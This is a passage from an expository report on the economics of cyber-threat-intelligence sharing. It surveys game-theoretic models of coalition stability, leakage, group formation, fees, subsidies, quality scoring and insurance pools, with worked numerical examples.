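The stability test assumes that an organisation thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. The organisation does not need to calculate the stable size in advance. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) models organisations that decide in each round whether to take part, based on the previous round. Under the paper's conditions, the number of participants settles to within one participant of the equilibrium number.

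Organisations that look further ahead may behave differently. In the illustration with full leakage and six contributors, each member gets 88.4. A member that left would get 96.9 if the other five stayed, but two more would then leave before membership settled at three, and everyone outside would get 87.5. A member that foresees this stays, so a coalition of six can hold together. The prospect of further exits does not deter members of a coalition of five, who get only 86.9 each and would do better outside a coalition of three. It also does not deter members of a coalition of seven or more, because exits would stop at six and leave the outsiders with 98.4.

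Farsighted members can therefore reach the best coalition size in this example, but only if they trust that the others would really leave. Grabisch and colleagues place farsightedness between the optimistic belief that nobody else will react and the fear that the whole agreement will collapse.

A centre can also penalise members who leave. In an example by Grabisch and colleagues, an exit charge can lead to a larger stable coalition. In the illustration with full leakage, a charge of 8.5 would keep six members together, since each would otherwise gain 8.4 by leaving. But it would not attract a fourth member to a coalition of three, and an organisation that expected to want to leave might never join. Losing discounts or committee seniority would have a similar effect and might be easier to accept.

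Another remedy is to require a minimum number of members, like the ratification thresholds that economists have studied for climate treaties. If sharing started only once six organisations had signed, each of the six would be choosing between 88.4 and nothing, because refusing would mean no sharing. This works well for the initial signing but less well afterwards. If one member left, the other five would do better to keep sharing than to carry out the threat to stop.

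### When members also decide how much to invest

Contributions in the illustration are all the same size, but in *Join Up or Stay Away?*, Guo, Liu and Nault (2024) let organisations choose how much to invest as well as whether to join. They model computer infrastructure that several jurisdictions share, such as systems for exchanging health records, but much of their model also applies to a sharing centre.

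The game has two stages. In the first, each of n identical organisations decides whether to join a single coalition. In the second, a coordinator chooses each member's investment to maximise the members' combined net gain, while each outsider chooses its own. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- κ, the weight of other organisations' investments in an organisation's benefit, from 0 to 0.5. Its own investment has a weight of 1 − κ.
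- β, the fraction of this spillover that survives when either organisation is outside the coalition. It lies between 0.5 and 1.
- α, the coalition's cost level, between 0 and 1. A lower α means larger savings from working together.
- p, the basic cost of investment. An outsider that invests g pays pg².

β is close to leakage in the sense used here, though it covers only the benefit that comes from others' investments.

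A coalition's cost is αp times the square of its members' total investment, and the members split it equally. If each of j members invests g, each pays αpjg². This is less than an outsider would pay for the same investment only if αj is below 1, so the cost advantage disappears as the coalition grows. Guo, Liu and Nault include this effect to represent the difficulty of coordinating many different systems.

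The coordinator chooses an investment of (1 + (j − 2)κ) / (2αjp) for each member, which falls as the coalition grows. Each outsider invests (1 − κ) / (2p), whatever the size of the coalition. Substituting these amounts into the test for internal stability gives a condition for coalitions of three or more. A member stays if

(1 + (j − 2)κ)² / j − 2κβ(1 + (j − 3)κ) ≥ α(1 − κ)².

The first term reflects the gain from being in the coalition, and the second reflects what a member would still receive after leaving. A higher β makes leaving more attractive, and a higher α makes membership more expensive.

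Guo, Liu and Nault prove that any outcome is possible, from no coalition to one that includes everybody, even though the organisations are identical. Their formulas give the following results for α = 0.25 and the values used in their charts, ten organisations and κ = 0.35.

| β | Organisations that join | Best number for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 7 |
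| 1.00 | 2 | 5 |

Increasing what outsiders receive (β) from 0.55 to 0.60 halves the membership. The best number of members also falls as β rises, because outsiders then miss less and adding members mainly adds coordination costs. Low membership can understate a coalition's benefit. At β = 0.60, the five members still achieve about two-thirds of the possible improvement over having no coalition, partly because each invests two and a half times as much as an outsider.

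Lower coalition costs cannot always make up for leakage. In a sector of ten organisations, a coalition of all ten is unstable whenever β is above about 0.60, however low its costs are. With fifty organisations, the limit falls to 0.52. In most cases the stable coalition is smaller than the best one, though the paper also finds a small range of conditions in which it is larger.

The proposed remedy is a payment to each member that depends on the size of the coalition. A government would announce the payments before organisations decide whether to join, and it would not need to know α. Members of a coalition of two always receive a subsidy. Members of larger coalitions also receive one if β is high and there are many organisations. Otherwise, members of smaller coalitions of three or more pay a tax, and members of larger ones receive a subsidy. When public money has an additional cost, such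 as interest, both subsidies and taxes should be smaller.

At β = 0.60 and p = 0.25, for example, each of ten members would gain 5.78, but any one of them could gain 6.22 by leaving. A subsidy of 0.45 each, or 4.5 in total, would keep everyone in. This would raise the total net gain from 48.4 to 57.8, before counting any extra cost of public funds. The subsidy looks like good value, but the members cannot finance it themselves, because a fee of 0.45 each would cancel it out. Guo, Liu and Nault accept this and do not require their scheme to balance its budget.

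They also rule out penalties for outsiders, since a government may have no authority to impose them. In climate policy, *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares incentives for members with sanctions on outsiders. Both sustained coalitions of similar size, but incentives gave higher total payoffs, while sanctions cut emissions more. A sharing centre can seldom punish outsiders, though a regulator or a large customer might be able to.

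The model fits threat intelligence less well in some respects. It adds benefits together, so outsiders never respond to others' protection by cutting their own spending, although that response was the main problem in Gordon and colleagues' model. Adding benefits also ignores the overlap between shared items. The coordinator sets members' security budgets, which most sharing centres cannot do. The general pattern held when organisations had two different cost levels, but the model allows only one coalition and so leaves out rival groups.

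All 27 member states joined the European Union's Digital COVID Certificate, the paper's main example. This is consistent with low costs, because countries could share software, and with a low β, because travellers from non-participating countries faced delays. Guo, Liu and Nault use the certificate as an illustration and do not estimate α or β from data.

### Why fees may not pay for the best level of security

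A centre without outside money has to find its rewards in what the beneficiaries will pay. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that this isn't always enough. When security spills over to organisations that stay out, no system of fees and rewards can guarantee all of the following in every case:

- Every organisation invests the amount that minimises the group's total cost, counting both security spending and expected losses.
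- Every organisation prefers taking part to being the only one that opts out.
- Fees at least cover rewards.

The proof assumes that every organisation knows the others' costs and risks, so it does not depend on private information or misreporting. The theorem by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont in the previous section, by contrast, concerned firms that could misreport their benefits. The model also assumes that more security by one organisation never makes another less safe, that security brings diminishing returns, and that a dollar of fees is as bad as a dollar of losses. When one organisation opts out, the others keep cooperating and choose what is best for them as a group, while the outsider responds in its own interest. Naghizadeh and Liu call the outcome the exit equilibrium.

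One of the two counterexamples is a network with a hub, such as a cloud provider with nine business customers. The hub's security protects all ten firms, while a customer's security protects only that customer and the hub. Suppose each firm's expected loss is 100e^(−z), where z is the total security protecting it, and a unit of security costs 10.

Without a scheme, the hub buys 2.3 units for 23.0, and every firm expects to lose 10. For the group as a whole, the hub should buy 4.6 units for 46.1, which reduces each firm's expected loss to 1. The customers buy nothing in either case. Buying the larger amount lowers the total cost from 123 to 56 but raises the hub's own cost from 33 to 47, so the hub needs a reward of at least 14.

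The nine customers each gain 9 from the scheme, together more than enough to pay the hub, but none will pay more than 0.11 to join. If one opted out, the hub would still buy enough security for itself and the other eight, and that customer's expected loss would rise only from 1 to 1.11. The nine together will therefore pay at most 1, which leaves the scheme 13 short. With this loss function, the most that a scheme for N firms can collect after paying the hub is 10(1 − ln N), which is negative for three or more firms.

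A fee of 1.6 per customer would pay the hub and leave every firm better off than with no scheme. Many studies of incentive schemes require only this, but Naghizadeh and Liu argue that it is the wrong test when security spills over to outsiders. An organisation that considers opting out expects the scheme to continue without it, so the test should compare joining with staying outside a scheme that still runs. The two tests are the same for an excludable good, because an organisation that opts out gets nothing whether or not the scheme continues.

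The other counterexample approximates a network in which everyone is only as safe as the least protected organisation. It also runs a deficit once the network is large enough. The size at which this happens depends on a parameter ρ, which sets how closely safety in the model depends on the weakest organisation. The deficit appears with three organisations at ρ = 1, but not until there are ten at ρ = 5.

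These examples prove that no scheme works for every network, but Naghizadeh and Liu also find cases where all of the conditions hold. In one, organisations depend more on others' security than on their own, so they agree to raise their spending together. In another, organisations that rely heavily on others pay better-placed ones to invest more. In both cases, an organisation will pay to stay in if the others would respond to its leaving by no longer investing, forcing it to protect itself, but not if they would carry on as before.

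*Opting Out of Incentive Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) extends the impossibility result to risk-averse organisations. It also shows that a stable coalition of some organisations can form under a given scheme and improve security, though not to the optimal level. For most sharing centres, this is a more realistic aim than full membership with ideal investment. The hub example also suggests charging large customers, because one whose exit would noticeably reduce the hub's spending will pay more than many small ones that each make little difference.

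### Minimum size and chain exits

Besides leakage, fixed costs such as staff and software can keep membership low, because a small membership may be unable to cover them. Suppose the centre in the ten-organisation illustration costs 180 a year to run and splits this equally among its members. At 50 per cent leakage, each member is willing to pay at most 40, whatever the centre's size. Four members would have to pay 45 each, while five would pay 36, so the centre's minimum viable size is five.

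With ten members the fee is 18, so a full centre is stable. An empty centre is also stable, because a single founder would have to pay 180. Organisations that decide one at a time will never start this centre, even though all ten would benefit. Five of them have to commit together, or someone has to cover the early losses.

If members differ in how much they would pay, one exit can set off others. Suppose the ten members would pay at most 60, 50, 42, 36, 31, 27, 24, 22, 20 and 19, so all accept a fee of 18. Then another company buys the member that would pay 60 and withdraws it from the centre.

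| Members left | Fee for each | Limits of the members that leave next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 19 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 20 and 22 |
| 6 | 30 | 24 and 27 |
| 4 | 45 | 31, 36 and 42 |
| 1 | 180 | 50 |

The centre closes, although nine members were content with the original fee. If the member whose limit was 19 had left instead, the fee would have risen to 20 and the other nine would have stayed. The centre could have stopped the collapse by keeping the fee at 18 and covering the missing 18 from a reserve while it looked for a new member.

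Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, analyse this kind of collapse in general terms. In federated learning, organisations jointly train a machine-learning model without pooling their data. The model's quality depends on how many take part, as the value of a sharing centre does. Each organisation has a threshold, the smallest net gain for which it will participate. If x is the share of organisations taking part in one round and U(x) is the gain from participating at that level, the share in the next round is

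F(U(x)),

where F(u) is the fraction of organisations with a threshold of u or less.

Participation settles at a share for which this formula returns the same share, and there may be several such levels. A level is stable if a small drop in participation causes a smaller drop in the next round, and unstable if it causes a larger one. An unstable level between two stable ones is a tipping point. Participation recovers from a shock if it stays above this point. If it falls below, organisations keep leaving until participation reaches the lower stable level, a process Kim and colleagues call a domino exit.

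There is provably no tipping point if, at every level of participation, a change causes a proportionally smaller change in the next round. For a sharing centre, each exit would have to cause fewer than one further exit on average. This condition guarantees only that participation settles at a single level, which could be low. An unpopular centre that nobody depends on would satisfy it.

Kim and colleagues propose an automatic safeguard for cases where a tipping point does exist. The operator watches for falling participation, unusually large fluctuations and growing clusters of suspicious behaviour. When all three appear together, it switches to safer rules, such as stricter audits, and returns to the normal rules only once participation recovers. A sharing centre could freeze fees instead. The safeguard suits gradual declines better than the sudden loss of a large member. A centre with annual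 renewals may see a decline only once a year.

The model simplifies heavily by assuming that, at a given level of participation, all organisations gain the same from participating and differ only in their thresholds. Kim and colleagues tested their framework in simulations, and they acknowledge that a real operator would know neither the thresholds nor the gains. A centre could still ask members each year what fee would make them leave, though some would understate it to keep the fee down.

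Which members leave first also matters. In the climate model, small countries are the most eager to leave. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* reaches the opposite conclusion for institutions that train a detection model together. Large institutions and those with better data do well on their own, so they need a larger gain to take part. Without rewards for contributions, these institutions can leave and the coalition can unravel. When a few large companies find most of the attacks, threat intelligence sharing resembles the second case. A fee that rises with size could then drive out the members that supply the most intelligence, unless their rewards rise too.

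## Letting organisations sort themselves into groups

The models in the previous section allow only one coalition, which each organisation either joins or stays out of. In practice, a bank may be able to choose between a national sharing centre, a group for banks and a private circle of trusted peers. Several groups can also work better than one, because adding members to a group can increase false alarms.

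*Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) describes radars and other monitoring stations that pool their readings to detect a target. Pooling makes them less likely to miss the target but more likely to raise a false alarm, so a merger can leave two groups worse off. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* reports that the same trade-off limits the size of groups of radio users. As an invented example, suppose each organisation independently spots 30 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance each day of wrongly flagging a harmless address. If every member blocks whatever any member flags, a group of ten misses only 3 per cent of attacks but has almost a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful block each day. If members will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance, the group can't grow beyond ten. If each member's daily chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent, the limit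 is five.

### Ranking the available groups

In a hedonic game, each organisation ranks the groups it could belong to only by who else is in them. Each organisation belongs to exactly one group and may be its only member. Drèze and Greenberg introduced the idea in *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980).

An arrangement is Nash-stable if no organisation would rather move to another group or be alone. This extends the previous section's test for a stable coalition to several groups at once, and it suits open membership, where an organisation can join any group. Closed membership is better suited to individual stability, which requires only that no organisation would rather be alone or in another group that would accept it. A group accepts a newcomer if none of its members would be worse off.

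Suppose a contributor finds plenty of useful intelligence and a consumer finds none. If they are in the same group, the consumer gains 10 and the contributor loses 4 by sharing. Alone, each gets 0. The contributor therefore leaves any group they share, and the consumer then follows it to the next one. No arrangement is Nash-stable, and the moves could repeat for ever, a pattern researchers call run-and-chase.

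If joining requires consent, the contributor refuses, so staying apart is individually stable. The consumer is then unprotected, although sharing would have produced a total net gain of 6.

A centre could also require consent to leave, as a multi-year contract does. A group containing both the consumer and the contributor would then be stable too, because the consumer would not release the contributor. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) notes that organisations always stop moving eventually if both the old and the new group must agree to each move. Each move benefits the organisation that makes it and harms nobody, so the total gain rises with every move, and it cannot rise for ever. But a contributor that expected to be locked in would never join.

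In the earlier two-firm example, a fee of 7 would leave each side with a gain of 3. Staying together is then Nash-stable even with open membership, without excluding the consumer or stopping the contributor from leaving. Basic hedonic games leave out such payments and treat each organisation's ranking of possible groups as fixed. Drèze and Greenberg found that payments may be necessary even between separate groups to reach an outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

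### When a Nash-stable arrangement exists

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, proved that a Nash-stable arrangement always exists if preferences are additively separable and symmetric. Preferences are additively separable if each organisation i assigns a value vᵢⱼ, which may be negative, to every other organisation j, and values a group at the sum of these numbers for its other members. They are symmetric if vᵢⱼ = vⱼᵢ for every pair. The preferences of the consumer and the contributor are not symmetric, because one values the other at 10 but is valued at −4 in return.

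The conditions are enough because every voluntary move increases the total value of all pairs that share a group. A move changes only the pairs that include the organisation moving, and because values are symmetric, the total rises by exactly what that organisation gains. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only when no organisation wants to move.

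Fees can create the symmetry by splitting the net gain from sharing equally within each pair of organisations, so that each is worth the same to the other. The half rule produces this equal split when sharing costs nothing, and the payment of 7 produces it in the example. Additive preferences are harder to achieve because shared items overlap, so a new member is worth less to an organisation that already gets similar intelligence elsewhere.

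A Nash-stable arrangement can leave every organisation worse off than another arrangement would. Suppose A and B are worth 3 to each other, C and D are also worth 3 to each other, and any other two are worth 1 to each other. If A and B form one group and C and D another, each organisation gets 3. Each would get 5 in a single group of four, but only 2 by moving alone to the other group, so none of them moves. Two sector groups could remain separate for this reason even if every member would benefit from a merger. The groups would have to decide collectively to merge, as in the algorithms in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, where whole groups can merge or split.

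### When organisations keep moving

Groups can keep changing even when joining requires consent. Suppose A gains 2 from B's intelligence and 1 from C's, B gains 2 from C's and 1 from A's, and C gains 2 from A's and 1 from B's. In a group of three, each member would gain 3 but lose 4 through a leak. If A and B start together, B leaves to join C, C then leaves to join A, and A leaves to rejoin B. The cycle repeats indefinitely because each new partner is alone when asked and gains by accepting.

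*Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) found that, even under strong restrictions on preferences, such cycles can occur and some games have no individually stable arrangement. It also proved that predicting whether the moves will end is computationally hard in the types of game it studied.

*Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022) examined whether resentment would help end the moves between groups. If organisations value a group less after leaving it, they are less likely to return. This does not stop a run-and-chase, because the consumer never abandons anyone and so has no one to resent. Even requiring the old group's consent to leave does not guarantee that the moves end. They do end if organisations also join others only when they strictly prefer this to being alone.

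### An algorithm for threat intelligence

Abdul Wahab (2024), in *Dynamic Threat Intelligence Coalitions for Improved Cyber Defense Capabilities*, applied coalition formation directly to threat intelligence. Existing methods, including ISACs and automated platforms, often lack systematic ways to measure the quality and relevance of what members share. They also give organisations no mechanism for deciding by themselves whom to share with. The proposed method works as follows:

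1. Organisations use a set of metrics to assess how effective the shared intelligence is.
2. A preference function uses the results to compare the available groups.
3. Organisations join and leave groups according to these preferences.
4. The process ends at a Nash-stable arrangement, when no organisation has a reason to switch groups.

Abdul Wahab's experiments suggest that the method significantly improves the average times to detect and respond to an attack, and the rate at which defenders contain attacks.

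The last step requires a Nash-stable arrangement to exist and the moves to lead to it. Quality ratings do not ensure either, because a consumer can rate a contributor highly and get a low rating in return. Unless convergence is proved for the particular preference function, a centre using the algorithm would need to limit the number of moves.

Free-riding may continue even after organisations stop moving between groups. Suppose organisation 1 supplies intelligence rated 8, organisation 2 supplies intelligence rated 6, and organisation 3 supplies nothing, which counts as 0. Each organisation ranks groups by the average rating of the other members, perhaps because its analysts have limited time for each source, and gives being alone a score of 0.

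| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Organisation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| All three together | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The only Nash-stable arrangement is a single group of all three. Organisation 3 wants to join the other two, and neither of them will leave, because being alone would be worse. The algorithm would stop with organisation 3, the free-rider, in the group. If admission required consent, organisations 1 and 2 would keep it out.

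The ratings may also be unreliable. Collins and colleagues point out that firms first have to learn how to evaluate the security they gain from shared intelligence. They add that discoveries probably arrive at random over time, though none of the models they reviewed explicitly includes this. An organisation that found nothing last month may just have been lucky not to be attacked. If groups form based on short records, members will move between them because of luck.

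### Bargaining over groups

Hedonic games also assume that an organisation doesn't care what happens in other groups. This assumption fails when intelligence leaks, because an organisation may then benefit from a large group's protection without contributing anything. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) allows for such effects by letting a group's value depend on how everyone else is grouped.

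In their model, one organisation proposes a group and a division of its benefit. The other proposed members accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, they form the group and leave the negotiations for good. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal, after a delay that slightly reduces everyone's gains. Before accepting a proposal, each organisation works out which groups the rest will form.

Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, apply this to pollution control, which benefits every region equally. Threat intelligence with complete leakage would work in the same way. Suppose producing an amount z costs an organisation z²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to everyone. A group of s members then does best if each produces s, for a total of s². If the groups have sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, each member of group i gains

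(s₁² + s₂² + …) − sᵢ²/2.

The table gives the predicted groups and each organisation's net gain.

| Organisations | Groups that form | Gain in the smaller group | Gain in the larger or only group | Gain if all joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 7 | 2 and 5 | 27 | 16.5 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 8 | – | 32 | 32 |

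With four organisations, the first to move stays alone, because the other three will still find it worthwhile to cooperate. With five, an organisation that stayed alone would get 10.5, because the other four would split into one and three. That is less than the 12.5 it gets if everyone joins. Everyone also joins when there are eight organisations, and the next such numbers are 13 and 20.

With the same costs, the previous section's test for internal stability allows groups of at most three members, however many organisations there are. Ray and Vohra predict larger groups because organisations look ahead and cannot leave a group once they have joined. They prove that even when not everyone joins, one group contains more than half of the organisations, and that 100 organisations form no more than seven groups. In the table, the total gain is always at least about 80 per cent of the maximum.

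Some loss remains even though organisations in the model have full information and keep their promises. With four organisations, the three that cooperate could pay the outsider its 9.5 to join and still keep 7.5 each, more than their current 5.5. But all four would then want to be the one that holds out, and paying each of them 9.5 would cost 38, more than the total gain of 32. Ray and Vohra assume that a group cannot expand once it has formed. Most sharing centres can admit members later, so they could make such a deal, but others would then be encouraged to delay joining in the hope of a special price.

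When organisations differ, the outcome can also depend on who starts the negotiations. In an example from the 1999 paper, organisations 1 and 2 can gain 3 together, all three can gain 4, and any other group gains nothing. If 1 or 2 makes the first proposal, the two form a pair and leave organisation 3 out, because including it would raise the total gain but lower the average from 1.5 to 1.33. If organisation 3 starts, it can offer the others about 1.5 each and keep about 1, so all three join. Similarly, if a small utility waits for large companies to set up a sharing centre, they may have no reason to include it, but it might secure a place by proposing the centre itself.

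### How security vendors share

Security vendors have an unusual reason to be selective about sharing intelligence, since it is closely related to what they sell. In *Threat intelligence sharing between cybersecurity vendors*, Zrahia (2018) studied how they combine cooperation with competition. Zrahia compiled a dataset of vendors and their announced sharing relationships, then analysed it as a network. The analysis covered the network's structure, the characteristics of each relationship, and whether firms that shared had anything in common or did better in the market.

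Announcements are an imperfect record of who shares with whom, because some agreements may involve little intelligence and vendors may keep others private. Galloway and colleagues gathered more direct evidence in an experiment that used harmless programs to follow indicators from one vendor to another. They concluded that vendors make the whole system less useful when they share selectively. According to SC Media, a few "nexus vendors" dominated the sharing, which created bottlenecks and delays. The researchers also warned that geopolitical tensions could split the system.

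A network of this kind does not fit the models well. Hedonic games and Ray and Vohra's bargaining model both put each organisation in exactly one group, whereas a vendor can belong to several groups and can share with one partner without sharing with that partner's other partners. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that their approach does not capture networks. If a nexus vendor withdrew, organisations that had never dealt with it directly could lose intelligence.

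### Admission rules and the number of groups

Open membership works best for intelligence that contributors can send to another recipient with almost no extra effort or risk, such as routine indicators. A centre that admits everyone does not leave small organisations unprotected, and free-riders do little harm as long as contributors stay. Closed membership works better for detailed accounts of a breach, because each new member adds to the risk of a leak.

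Individual stability requires every member's consent to an admission, so a company could veto a competitor. A member that would lose slightly can also block a newcomer that would gain far more. A centre could instead admit any applicant that compensates existing members for their losses. A majority vote would limit the power of a single objector, but could lead a valuable contributor that voted against the newcomer to leave.

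Members of a single-sector group face similar attackers and use similar systems, so more of what they share is relevant. The Cyber Threat Alliance is one such group, for competing cybersecurity companies. Its president writes that the industry has struggled to sustain high-quality sharing on a large scale, especially under competitive pressure (Daniel, 2025, *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*). When a flaw in widely used software affects every sector, separate groups may duplicate each other's work investigating it.

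An organisation can belong to both a small group and a large one. A hospital could exchange breach details in a small health group and receive indicators from a large national centre. The health group could pass on warnings about common software after removing details that identify the victim. Drèze and Greenberg's result on payments between groups suggests that if one group supplies much more than it receives, the others may need to pay it.

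A group must also decide how much to reveal about its members' defences. A centre that published security ratings could give some members a reason to leave, since firms can rely on other firms' defences when they can see them. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan show that making more firms' costs and defences public can never stabilise an unstable coalition of all the firms.

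## Making paying members contribute

A member that has paid its participation fee can still withhold its findings. A flat annual fee covers the centre's costs, but a member pays the same whether it reports fifty attacks or none. Paying members for their findings out of the fees gives them a reason to share, provided the centre knows what each finding is worth. Researchers have proposed several other instruments, which differ in what the centre must observe and how members can exploit them.

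| Instrument | What the centre must observe | What it rewards | How a member can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge that changes over time | How many organisations have joined | Joining | Pay and stay silent |
| Quality score | The content of each submission | Accurate and relevant reports | Guess, or copy known findings |
| Insurance | Breaches and what they cost | Lower losses across the membership | Cut security spending, exaggerate losses |
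| Payment after confirmation | Whether each report proved right | Accurate estimates | Collect credit for obvious cases |
| Conditional access | Each member's record | Meeting the minimum | Do the minimum and save the rest |

### A charge that changes with membership

In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing* (2015), Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues let a sharing centre vary its charge as membership grows. In an evolutionary game, firms try a strategy, see how well it works and gradually move towards whatever does better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance.

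A firm's own security spending is worth G to it. (The paper uses G = a log(1 + I), where I is the amount spent and a is a scaling factor.) If two firms both join and share, each gets S times G, where S is greater than 1. Sharing lowers a firm's payoff by x because it takes effort and can harm the firm's reputation, and the centre charges a fee of c. The table gives a firm's payoff when it meets another firm.

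| | Other firm joins and shares | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Joins and shares** | SG − x − c | G − x − c |
| **Stays out** | G | G |

If α is the fraction of firms that have joined, it changes at the rate

α(1 − α)[α(S − 1)G − x − c].

The square bracket is the advantage of joining. It rises with α because a member gains only when it meets another member. Membership can settle at zero or at 100 per cent, or balance at

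α* = (x + c) / ((S − 1)G).

Zero membership is stable if x + c is positive, and full membership is stable if x + c is less than (S − 1)G. When both conditions hold, α* is a tipping point.

Suppose sharing is worth 10 to each of two members and costs each of them 4. With no charge, membership grows only if more than 40 per cent of firms already belong. A charge of 2 raises this threshold to 60 per cent, and a charge of 5 raises it to 90 per cent. At 6 or more, full membership is no longer stable. If no firms belong yet, the centre has to pay each member more than 4 to get membership started.

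Tosh and colleagues therefore recommend paying firms to join at first and charging them once membership passes the tipping point. Most of their simulations start with 65 of 100 firms as members. In the example, a centre with that share of firms would grow at a charge of 2 but collapse at a charge of 3. Once all the firms had joined, the centre could raise its charge to 5, but it would then collapse if slightly more than a tenth of them left.

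The model has no silent members, because every firm that joins also shares. If a firm could pay the charge and receive information without sharing any, it would get SG − c from meeting a sharer, while a sharing member would get SG − x − c. Both pay the charge, so the silent member is better off by x however high the charge is. Firms that copied the more successful strategy would stop sharing, and once nobody shared, they would leave because they were paying and receiving nothing. To prevent this, the centre would have to charge silent members at least 4 more than sharing members, so it would need to know which members were sharing.

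### Scoring the quality of submissions

Counting submissions is the easiest way to tell who shares, but it encourages padding. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, propose a score with four parts:

- Correctness is the share of a member's labels, such as the name of a malware family, that match an assessor's.
- Relevance gives more weight to the threats that matter most to the other members.
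- Utility gives more weight to informative labels than to vague ones.
- Uniqueness is the share of a member's items that nobody else has submitted.

The total is a weighted sum of the four, and each community chooses the weights. The assessor needs a reference collection of malware that analysts have already identified. If a file is not in the collection, a classifier assigns it to the family whose average member it most resembles.

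Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested all the parts except uniqueness on the labels that antivirus vendors gave to about 12,000 malware samples on VirusTotal. The samples came from 11 families, and the data ran from mid-2011 to mid-2013. For relevance, they gave a weight of 5 to malware aimed at particular organisations, 3 to trojans, and 1 to tools for flooding websites with traffic. For utility, they gave a score of 5 to a recognised family name, 2 to a generic label such as "trojan", and 1 to a label such as "suspicious".

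Vendors ranked very differently on quality than on volume. Three scored between the 80s and the high 90s for correctness, but most scored much lower for correctness than for volume. Some that had labelled a very large number of samples had total quality scores close to zero. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues call these vendors potential free-riders, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The vendors were naming malware for their own products and had no obligation to one another, and an antivirus program can block a file even if it gives the file an unhelpful name.

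A member that knew the scoring rules could exploit them. Zeus, a banking trojan, made up about 16 per cent of the samples, so a vendor that labelled every file Zeus would have been right that often and earned full marks for utility. A vendor that admitted its uncertainty by labelling files "suspicious" would have earned the minimum. A member that reports a new family also gets no credit for correctness, because the classifier can choose only among families in the reference collection. A uniqueness score would partly make up for this, but it would also reward invented entries.

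The centre can instead let recipients judge the items. In the prototype that Reittinger and colleagues built after their interviews, buyers give each item one to five stars and can comment on it. Until an item has ratings, buyers see the seller's average rating. Of the 15 interviewees, 13 would accept compulsory rating. Participants who later tried the prototype thought that members should rate 50 to 70 per cent of what they buy, and that two or three ratings per item could be enough.

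Two members could agree to praise each other's items, so the researchers suggest flagging pairs that rate each other unusually often. A more ordinary problem is that a busy analyst can meet the requirement by giving everything four stars. One participant recommended sending reminders within two weeks of a purchase, but few buyers would know by then whether an item had stopped an attack.

### Insurance in place of a fee

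A centre doesn't need to judge reports if each member bears part of the other members' losses. Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, propose insurance of this kind for the financial sector's sharing centre, which had over 7,000 members in 2010. They first analyse three kinds of membership fee in a model where each firm divides a fixed security budget between the fee and its own technology, which it needs to act on shared intelligence.

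If membership is free, either nobody shares or only the firm with the most to gain relative to its sharing cost does. Fees that rise with a firm's assets have similar results. They can even lead the firm with more to gain to free-ride, because a larger firm is entitled to more information and so has less need to share. The third kind of fee depends on how much information a firm requests. If the top fee also rises in proportion to the total that members have shared, extra sharing raises the fee just enough to leave each firm's protection unchanged, so nobody shares.

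Liu and colleagues would prefer to link the fee to what a member contributes, but they see a basic difficulty. A centre can count what a member discloses, but it can't easily find out how much the member is withholding. A member that discloses little may be hiding something or may have nothing to report.

Their insurance plan replaces the fee with a premium equal to the average expected loss of all members. A member that suffers a breach receives a payment from the pool in proportion to its share of the total losses. On average the payment covers the member's own loss, so its only remaining cost is the premium, which falls when any member becomes safer.

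Suppose a centre has 50 members and sharing an item costs the finder 4. If the item saves each of the other 49 members 10, the average loss falls by 9.8, and so does the finder's premium, so the finder shares it. If the item saves only one other member 10, the premium falls by 0.2. The finder then keeps the item, although sharing it would produce a total net gain of 6. The plan therefore works better for warnings that help many members than for warnings that help a few.

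The plan also gives members less reason to protect themselves. If spending 1 on security would cut a firm's expected loss by 5, an uninsured firm would spend it. In the pool, the firm's premium would fall by only 0.1, so it would not. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem but still conclude that the plan leads to the socially best level of sharing. Their equation for sharing has the same form as a social planner's, but it contains the members' lower security spending, so the two solutions generally differ. Members could also exaggerate their losses to claim a larger share of the pool.

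Small firms need a further incentive, because an equal premium makes them pay for large firms' losses. Suppose a small firm expects to lose 10 a year and a large one 90, and sharing would reduce these losses to 6 and 54. Each would pay a premium of 30, so the small firm would do better alone. Liu and colleagues propose that the large firm pay the small firm 40, half the difference between their original expected losses. The small firm would then receive a net 10 instead of losing 10, and the large firm would pay 70 instead of losing 90, so each would be 20 better off. A firm with very little to lose would be paid to join, so a centre would have to stop companies from registering tiny subsidiaries to collect the transfer.

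The researchers simulated 100 firms over 120 months, with uninsured firms facing a 10 per cent chance of a breach each month. Total losses fell over time under the plan. In the first few months, losses could be higher than without it, because the premium left less money for security technology. The simulation assumes that insured firms share what they learn from each breach and that uninsured firms share nothing, so it doesn't test the incentive.

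### Insuring shared software

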